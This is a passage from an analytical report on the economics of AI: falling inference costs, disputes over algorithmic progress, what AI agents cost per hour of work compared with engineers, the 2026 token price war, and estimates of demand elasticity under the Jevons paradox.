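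Speculative decoding also uses the chip's idle arithmetic capacity. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, say four, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as producing a single token. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first mistake and replaces that one with its own token. If only the first three predictions are right, the pass yields four tokens, with no loss of quality. The benefit shrinks when large batches are already keeping the chip busy.

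Caching avoids repeated work. As a model reads text, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. Hosts keep these in memory while the model writes and can also keep them between requests, which is why cached input is so cheap. For agents that resend a long history at every step, the hard part is keeping the stored data quickly accessible. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes how hosts have to route each request to the machine that holds its history and move older data into slower memory. The MIT study had no past cache prices and used current ones for its SWE-bench costs, so its results leave out any fall in cache prices.

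Finally, developers have trained models to reach the same answers with less reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million, almost nine times fewer. But each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

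The sceptical essay argues that chip-level improvements such as batching and speculative decoding can't sustain exponential gains forever, since a chip can't be more than fully used. A careless early setup might leave room for a 20-fold gain, and a well-tuned one for perhaps a threefold gain. New hardware allows some further gains, but the larger long-run savings would have to come from smaller models and shorter answers.

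### The dispute over catch-up progress

The MIT figure happens to match a well-known 2024 estimate for training by Anson Ho and others, who calculated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the recent rate is far higher. "Catch-up" progress is the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

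The post's author used an index that averages ten tests. For each score, the author tracked the least training compute used by any model to reach at least that score over time, then fitted a line. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the better-supported scores. The author's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

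Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result was due to two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author reran the numbers without them, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. He also objected that the rates varied too widely for the method to be reliable. Across the post's analyses, they ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and reached into the billions and beyond when the author included Grok 4. The author conceded that the exact number was uncertain but pointed out that most of the rates were well above threefold.

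Shah also co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). He and his co-authors had made a similar calculation and found a median of about tenfold, but put it in an appendix because they didn't trust it. Even so, he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, would take about 13 times less compute a year later. Despite their disagreement about method, this was close to the author's forecast of 20 times less.

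They did disagree about how much it matters that the estimate leaves out the cost of inference. Reasoning models can reach a score with less training because they do more computation at inference. The author didn't consider this a major concern, since the cost of a single task is usually small, but Shah replied that the cost does matter for tasks that are economically useful today. In one of the post's own examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, which was released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it generated about seven times as many tokens on the index and, by the author's estimate, cost roughly ten times as much to run, so a buyer would have seen the price go up.

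Another MIT paper gives reason to doubt that even the older threefold rate reflects a steady supply of new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. The gains they measured, together with gains reported elsewhere, explained less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest appears to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If so, a company that stopped adding compute would lose much of the measured progress. The weak point is the extrapolation from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger.

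Epoch AI's survey of the dispute estimates an improvement of about tenfold a year for training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. It attributes much of this improvement to better data, including data that other models generate.

The gap between these training estimates and the threefold figure for inference is smaller than it looks. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, so a 16- to 60-fold fall in training compute means a model four to eight times smaller, and roughly four to eight times cheaper per token. Longer reasoning offsets some of this saving.

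## The dispute over what AI agents cost per hour of work

Whether an employer should give a job to an AI agent depends on what the agent costs compared with a person doing the same job. That comparison requires measuring the job in human working time, so a falling price per benchmark question isn't enough.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, developed the standard measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the hardest take many hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times per task, and fitted this curve:

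chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person typically needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimate β and h separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. So h, the model's time horizon, is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

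The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. It doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update of the test, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again often won't help.

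The human hours in this measure also come from people who were new to the code, as freelancers or new hires would be. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An agent that costs $12 per contractor hour would therefore cost $60 to $216 per maintainer hour. It could save money for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but not for one with an expert on staff.

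### Ord's reading of the cost chart

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks how the cost of AI agents' work is changing. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task as long as its time horizon, divided by that length. If horizons and total costs both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If total costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

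METR deliberately spends more than enough to see each model's best performance, so Ord couldn't answer the question from its total spending. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plots each model's horizon (the length of task it can do) against spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point of contact its "sweet spot". Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon. Beyond it the gains shrink, and the curve eventually flattens into a plateau. Ord puts the start of the plateau at the point where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

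| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Any task length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

Models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the start of the plateau. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind the horizon trend.

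The hourly cost leaves out the cost of failure. If an employer tries the agent first and pays an engineer for the half of tasks it fails, the average bill is the agent's cost plus half the engineer's. Trying the agent therefore saves money only if the agent and the checking of its work together cost less than half as much as the engineer. On the chart's figures, a 45-minute task costs about $10 with GPT-5 and $90 with an engineer, so the average bill is about $55 before checking. A two-hour task costs $240 with either one, so trying GPT-5 first raises the average bill to $360 before checking.

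The evidence that hourly costs are rising over time is weak. Ord compared costs with horizons for a few models but did not plot costs against release dates or fit a trend. Grok 4, from July 2025, has the same 40-cent sweet spot as Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model with a shorter horizon. The highest costs are the least certain. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. At a quarter of the charted price, o3 would cost about $88 an hour at its full horizon, less than the engineer costs.

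### Reinforcement learning and longer outputs

Ord also has a theory of why costs should keep rising, based on developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning (RL) to build reasoning models. In RL, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of much longer outputs. These longer outputs add to the cost of every request. In one of Ord's examples, the trained model could use reasoning about 30 times as long, and most of its improvement came from that extra length. In an earlier essay, Ord estimated that RL added only six percentage points on a set of hard maths problems when the number of tokens stayed the same.

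Ord's best-known figure comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME, a maths competition, over a roughly 100-fold range of compute. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning (RL) compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Because compute is on a logarithmic scale, half the slope means that the same gain needs twice as many factors of ten, so the climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The rounded scores alone would give a figure nearer 4,000, but a later OpenAI chart supports Ord's number. Across the training of o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

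RL on this scale was affordable because it began as a tiny part of training. If RL starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training, the initial training on text, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that developers have nearly exhausted the cheap gains from RL and will have to rely on longer, more expensive outputs.

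Epoch AI replied in February 2026, agreeing that extra inference often buys more than extra RL but doubting the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes depend on few data points. In another study, one RL method had more than twice the slope of another, though that study used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of its costs. The 10,000-fold figure fairly describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on one kind of maths test, but later methods may have made it obsolete.

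The UK's AI Security Institute has broader evidence that the best results require long outputs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave up to 12 models token budgets far above the usual limits on seven benchmarks. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits in advanced maths, command-line tasks and several other areas. Newer models usually did better at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. But harder tasks usually take people longer too, so a larger token bill doesn't by itself make an agent less competitive.

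### Bigger jobs or costlier work

Ryan Greenblatt makes this point against Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. An agent that costs $2 for a one-hour job and $20 for a ten-hour job costs $2 an hour both times. If it starts costing $20 for the one-hour job, its cost relative to a person has risen tenfold. Greenblatt would use the term "inference scaling" only for this higher spending on the same job. A developer can't keep improving an agent this way for long, because the agent eventually costs more than the person.

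He expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to the length of the job up to some limit, after which more spending achieves less and less. A better model raises that limit. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Ord's hourly cost already allows for longer jobs, so the distinction doesn't refute him. He and Greenblatt disagree about whether new models can do longer jobs while costing a small fraction of a person's pay. Greenblatt thinks they can, but the curves in his post are invented to illustrate the idea. One way to settle the question would be to cap spending at the same small share of human cost for every model and measure how fast the horizon grows.

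Ord replied in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post that in METR's data a newer model isn't always cheaper for the same job, since the curves for several of OpenAI's reasoning models cross. Greenblatt responded that those curves show what happens when an agent is cut off early. An agent given a large budget may leave part of the job until late, as GPT-5 did, and so look worse at low budgets than one told to keep costs low. Ord accepted this point. His hourly costs are therefore closer to upper limits than to the lowest prices at which the models could do the work.

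The MIT finding that record-setting models cost three to 18 times more each year is better evidence for Ord's view. The benchmark questions stayed the same, so longer jobs can't explain the rise. But those costs started very low. On GPQA Diamond, o3 averaged $0.30 a question, and an agent at that price could become many times more expensive and still cost less than an expert.

### How long a high price lasts

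Epoch AI's other objection is that Ord's cost analysis includes only models that were state of the art at release, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the same abilities later become. Its main example is FrontierMath, where the cost of achieving about the same score fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, and it gives the hypothetical example of a job that an AI can at first do only for $50,000. The table compares a tenfold yearly decline with a threefold one, roughly the rate the MIT study attributes to better algorithms alone.

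| Years after the first success | Tenfold yearly fall | Threefold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $16,667 |
| 2 | $500 | $5,556 |
| 3 | $50 | $1,852 |

Suppose an engineer would need 40 hours for the job and would cost $4,800. The agent becomes cheaper than the engineer after about a year at the faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one.

The wait in years for an agent's price to fall to the human price is log(starting price ÷ human price) ÷ log(yearly factor). An agent that starts at three times the human cost, as o3 may have, needs about six months at the faster rate or a year at the slower one. At 30 times the human cost, the wait is about 18 months or three years. If prices keep falling, the high cost of any particular job is temporary, as Epoch argues, though a company that always wants the newest ability will always pay the starting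 price. Ord predicts that the delay will keep growing, which would require each new generation to start at a higher multiple of human cost than the last, or price declines to slow. His data don't establish either.

### METR's cost comparison of July 2026

METR (2026) has since compared people and agents directly in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

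The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. It priced that work at $150 an hour and rounded the total to $2,500.

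METR then let six models spend up to about $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR checked it. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 at the top. Newer models from the same companies achieved more on a similar budget, as Greenblatt's argument would suggest, but returns fell quickly. Opus 4.8's final improvement was about 1.5%, which would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of that gain was worth adopting.

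These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR's setup was wasteful, since it gave each agent 32 chips around the clock, and experiments made up most of the cost. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cost less without changing the horizons much.

An employer can also start with an agent and then switch to a person. In a companion note, METR (2026) explains that the best time to switch is when the next dollar would achieve more if spent on the person than on the agent, which happens before total spending on the agent reaches its expenditure horizon. This calculation treats the two as working separately, and METR hasn't measured how much a contestant could achieve with an agent's help.

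## The token price war of 2026 and the Jevons paradox

In January 2025, cheap models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek alarmed investors, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% in one day. If AI needed less computing, the companies that sell computing stood to earn less. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, took the opposite view and tweeted "Jevons paradox strikes again!", according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026).

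The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's coal consumption, because people would keep finding new uses for cheaper power. Applied to AI, the argument is that each fall in the price of tokens increases use so much that total spending rises. This is a stronger claim than Altman's remark that people use much more AI as it gets cheaper, since use can rise while spending falls. In August 2026 Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that the valuations of AI companies depend on how strongly demand responds to price.

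### Why 1 is the dividing line

Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use when the price falls by 1%. Spending is price times use. If the elasticity is a constant e, and the price falls to a fraction f of its old level, then use grows by a factor of f^(−e) and spending changes by a factor of f^(1−e). When the price halves:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
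|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls 29% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as much | Doubles |

Rising token use alone isn't evidence of the paradox, because people buy more of almost anything that gets cheaper. Jevons was writing about coal, and its counterpart in AI is compute. Tokens correspond to the work that steam engines did by burning coal.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that when tokens get cheaper, total compute and total spending rise under the same condition. In a competitive market, the price of a token equals the cost of producing it. If better methods halve the compute per token, the price also halves, and total compute and spending rise only if customers more than double their use. In real markets, profit margins and chip prices also change, so compute and spending may not rise or fall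 together.

### From shortages to price cuts

Customers of Ramp, which issues corporate cards, increased their average monthly spending on tokens 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. "Tokenmaxxing" was slang for a period when technology workers used AI almost without limit.

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. The share of its roughly 5,000 engineers using Claude Code had jumped from 32% to 84%, and each user cost $500 to $2,000 a month, according to the software vendor Rework. That comes to between $2.1 million and $8.4 million a month. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, said it was hard to connect the growing Claude bill with anything of value to customers.

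Changes in billing exposed more companies to this kind of surprise. Under a flat subscription, heavy use costs the buyer nothing extra. On 1 June, GitHub moved its coding assistant Copilot from flat rates to token-based charges. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that AI companies increasingly bill businesses this way.

Tokens were also getting more expensive on average. The LLM Token Expenditure Index, from the data firm Silicon Data, rose by over 60% between December 2025 and mid-July, which Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* attributes to soaring demand for data-centre computing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said cloud providers had sold out of Nvidia's chips. The investor Tomasz Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5, and that the price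 of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. These were prices for better models, and the cost of a fixed level of capability was still falling.

The "expenditure" index measures the average price of a million tokens, not total spending, but its name misled some people. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, and presented this as an example of the Jevons paradox. The index's doubling actually meant that buyers were paying more per token. Other measures showed no such rise. YipitData, which combines data from OpenRouter and the big cloud platforms, found a 6% fall in early 2026, after a 39% fall in the second half of 2025.

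The price war began in July. OpenAI had launched three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: Luna, the cheapest; Terra, in the middle; and Sol, the most capable. Three weeks later it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. OpenAI attributed the cuts to lower serving costs, and Willison (2026) quotes its account of using Sol to find calculations that the chips could skip or run in parallel. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both explanations are probably right, since a company with lower costs still needs a reason to pass the savings on. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling investors that Luna was cheaper than some of the Chinese models.

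Later that month, OpenAI halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic made large cuts to the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. List prices usually don't show the full cost of using a model, and they didn't here. Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the charge for writing to the cache, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost $3.69 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) attributes the increase to more expensive answers and reasoning.

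Even so, average prices fell sharply. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's index fell from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 by late October. Ramp's index, which covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, was down 48% from its February peak.

Rents for AI chips rose while token prices fell. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes from this that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is widening. The comparison can't establish that, because rents are per hour and token prices are per token. If a chip's rent rises by 30% while better software lets it produce three times as many tokens an hour, the cost of each token falls by 57%. Higher rents do suggest that demand for computing stayed strong through the price war. But AI companies also rent chips to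 train models, so rents are a poor guide to how much customers were using.

### OpenRouter's summer discount

The closest thing to a price experiment took place on OpenRouter, which sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. OpenAI's own cuts on 30 July raised the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Sol stayed at full price, so it is a useful comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with use from 8 to 26 July. The last column of the table multiplies the change in use by the fraction of the original price still charged.

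| Model | Price from 30 July, as a share of launch price | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

The figure for Luna is a lower limit, because its discount was only 50% for the first three of the 19 days. If customers had used the same amount every day, spending on Luna would have risen about 2.3-fold. They probably used more after the deeper cut, so the actual increase lies between the lower limit and 2.3-fold. Spending rose in either case, and the table's figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

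The starting point slightly inflates the growth of both models, because they had been on sale for less than three weeks and use of a new model tends to grow anyway. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day, grew by only 11%, so early growth probably explains only a small part of the jump, unless many people who would have moved to Sol chose Terra instead.

A bigger problem is that extra spending on Luna and Terra isn't the same as extra spending on AI. Their combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while the share of other companies' models fell by 5.3 percentage points and that of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9. OpenRouter concludes that roughly three-quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI. But because shares must add up to 100%, the other models' combined share would have fallen by the same amount even if every extra token were new demand.

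Volumes are more informative. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1% to 12.4%, so traffic on the platform can't have grown by much more than 14%. For every 100 tokens the platform handled before the discount, it handled about 114 during it. Luna and Terra accounted for 0.7 of the 100 and about 9 of the 114, and all other models accounted for 99 and about 105.

The other models kept growing, by about 6%. If they would have grown by 14% without the discount, they would have reached about 113, and all eight of Luna and Terra's extra tokens came from these other models. If they would have grown by 6% regardless, all eight were new demand. OpenRouter had no group of customers without access to the discount, so its data can't separate diverted tokens from new demand. The difference matters a great deal for total spending, because a customer who moves a job from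 a more expensive rival to Luna adds less to OpenAI's sales than they take away from the rival's.

When the discount ended, OpenAI's list-price cuts stayed in place, so both prices doubled, Luna's from 10% to 20% of its launch price and Terra's from 40% to 80%. Yet over the next six days, average daily use of the two models was 1.38 times its level during the discount. Only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used them continued to do so, so some large accounts must have grown enormously. Something other than price was driving use up after 14 August, and it may well have been doing so earlier, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers.

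### Whether the paradox "broke"

Spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November, as weekly use of paid models grew 44-fold and the average price per token fell by 83%. Lanz (2026), in *AI Usage Is Exploding, But Nobody’s Paying More*, gives OpenRouter's elasticities as 5.5 for the second quarter, 1.6 for the third and 1.2 for the fourth up to 16 November. In the last four weeks of the data, use was 39% higher than in the previous four while spending barely changed, which implies an elasticity of about 1.

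Growth in spending was approaching zero, which happens when the elasticity approaches 1. Kedrosky (2026) confuses the two in *Chart of the Day*, describing the elasticity itself as falling ever closer to zero.

Ramp's data has the same pattern. Its customers' spending on tokens jumped 42% in July, then rose only 1.5% over August and September combined, even as their token use kept growing. In October, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), spending on AI rose 1.65% while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. If the two figures cover the same purchases, customers used about 29% more tokens, which implies a price elasticity of just under 1.1.

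Eric Glyman, one of Ramp's chief executives, said in November that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke", though he added that the change might not be permanent. "Broke" is fair if the paradox predicts that price cuts raise total spending, but spending had levelled off rather than collapsed. The conclusion also depends on the dates chosen, since Ramp's customers increased their token spending by 8.9% from 23 September to 23 October.

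Ramp's figures also change a lot after publication. For the top 1% of spenders, Ramp first estimated July spending at about $7,400 per employee. A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gave $7,976, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gave $9,873, because Ramp had added more AI vendors. The total revision is about a third, far larger than most of the monthly changes that made headlines. In late November, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Axios that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest. That fits August, when spending per employee in this group fell, but not October, when it rose 9% to $10,200.

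Kharazian thinks the main causes of the slowdown are price cuts at the frontier and better cheap models. Glyman's explanation is that much office work needs only a certain level of ability, so once a cheap model reaches it, a more capable one adds little. Companies' behavior is consistent with this. Some made cheaper models the default for all staff, and the share of tokens going to frontier models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% within weeks.

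Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant in 2025, even as the price of a given capability fell sharply, because customers kept moving to better models. In 2026, many customers paid less per token instead of upgrading. OpenRouter sees this more in large enterprises than in young companies that build their products around AI.

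New uses could still restart the growth in spending. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. That is the kind of new demand Jevons had in mind, though Ramp expects support teams to rely on the cheaper models.

### Why trends are a poor measure of elasticity

An elasticity is meant to describe how buyers respond when the price changes and everything else stays the same. But in 2026, use also rose because models improved, companies learned to run agents and new customers arrived. Calculating an elasticity from trends attributes the whole increase to lower prices.

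OpenRouter's 44-fold growth is consistent with very different price elasticities. If the elasticity were 0.8, the fall in price would have raised use about fourfold, and other causes would account for the remaining 11-fold increase. Without those other causes, spending would have fallen. If the elasticity were 1.2, the fall in price would account for an eightfold increase and other causes for a fivefold one.

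Quarterly figures are even less reliable, because the calculation divides growth in use by the fall in price. When use doubles in a quarter, the calculated elasticity is 5.4 if the price falls by 12%, and 1 if it falls by half. OpenRouter's drop from 5.5 to 1.2 could therefore have happened because prices began falling faster or other sources of growth slowed, even if buyers did not become less sensitive to price.

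Flat spending on Ramp is also evidence against the paradox. If better models and new customers were adding to demand in August and September, and spending still didn't grow, the price elasticity of demand was probably below 1. But a company can't redesign its work within weeks of a price cut, so a run of fast cuts may hold spending down until new uses catch up.

The average price also depends on how people use AI. In the earlier billing example, the agent session used 6,000 times as many tokens as the chat answer but cost only 230 times as much, so its average price per token was 96% lower. If a company replaced chat answers with agent sessions, the trend calculation would give an elasticity of 2.7, even though no price had changed. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Axios that long agent sessions were contributing to the fall in average prices in this way.

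Switching to cheaper models has a similar effect. On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, the average price per token fell by 23.2% in August. Among teams that were already heavy users in July, the median fall was only 7.6%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Open-weight models rose from 13% of the gateway's tokens in April to 56% in August, but accounted for only 14% of spending. At those shares, a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model, so moving work to open-weight models lowers the average price even if no seller cuts prices.

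### Estimates from economists

Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, so improvements in model quality can't distort the result. They measured how a host's traffic changed when its price changed relative to the others. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on what else they controlled for. A cruder comparison across different models gave 0.55, because better models are both more expensive and more popular.

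The margin of error around the 1.11 estimate runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below 1. Some of the response to price also comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheap hosts. And a customer who changes hosts adds to one company's traffic without using any more AI. The elasticity for the whole market should therefore be lower than for a single host. Demirer and colleagues take their results as evidence against the paradox in the short run, but leave open the possibility that it holds over several years.

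*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a study of 27 weeks to February 2026, gives a lower figure of 0.78. The list prices of individual models hardly changed in that time, so David Lisk grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and used the average price of each tier. This brings back the problem that an average can fall when customers switch models within a tier, though Lisk uses statistical methods intended to limit it.

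Lisk's estimate also depends on a guess about how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter. The figure of 0.78 assumes that the outside market is as large as OpenRouter. If it is half as large, the elasticity becomes 1.10. Both guesses look far too small. *State of AI* put OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025 at about a trillion tokens a day, when OpenAI's own service for developers was averaging about 8.6 trillion. The larger guess gives the lower elasticity, which suggests that a realistic one would lower it further, but Lisk tested only values close to the original guess.

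Neither study covers the price war. Together with the autumn data, they suggest that short-run elasticity is not well above 1, though it could still be slightly above 1.

### How much of the market the data covers

OpenRouter handles a small share of AI spending. By late September it was processing 164 trillion tokens a week at an average of $0.14 per million, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, which comes to about $23 million a week. Anthropic alone averaged about $630 million a week in revenue in the first half of the year. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly developers who chose a service built for comparing and switching models, so they probably react to prices more than a large company with one main supplier does. Open-weight models account for about 60% of the tokens there. Ramp found that only 6.4% of its AI-buying customers used a routing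 service.

Ramp has a broader base of more than 70,000 American businesses, but 1% of companies account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). This means that at most about 700 companies account for most of Ramp's total, and many of them are venture-backed technology firms. The median business on Ramp spends $16 per employee per month.

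The AI companies' sales have grown faster than AI spending among Ramp's customers. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) compares a 4.7-fold rise in that spending with a 13.6-fold rise in Anthropic's sales. The comparison is rough, since Tunguz's figures for tokens and prices on Ramp imply that spending rose 6.3-fold. OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, while token spending on Ramp grew by about 44%. But nearly all of Ramp's growth that quarter came in July, so OpenAI's figure doesn't rule out a slowdown from August.

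Anthropic, one of the two leaders, earned about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from metered business use, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and consumers on flat subscriptions or free plans pay nothing for an extra token, so a cut in the token price gives them no direct reason to use more.

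## Compute scaling to 2030 and how it is paid for

AI companies and their suppliers are building data centres for far higher sales than they have today, so slower growth in token spending could leave them with unused capacity. The argument for building anyway rests on the first and third of Altman's *Three Observations*. The first is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. The third is that the value of each equal step up in intelligence grows at a "super-exponential" rate. Altman therefore sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

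### What a scaling law predicts

The first observation comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training runs of different sizes. The usual form is a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. For example, if α is 0.15, using ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left.

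Taking logarithms gives Altman's version: −ln(L − E) = α × ln C − ln A. If "intelligence" means the left-hand side, it rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. But the formula predicts only loss, not whether a model can do work that customers would pay for, such as keeping a company's accounts.

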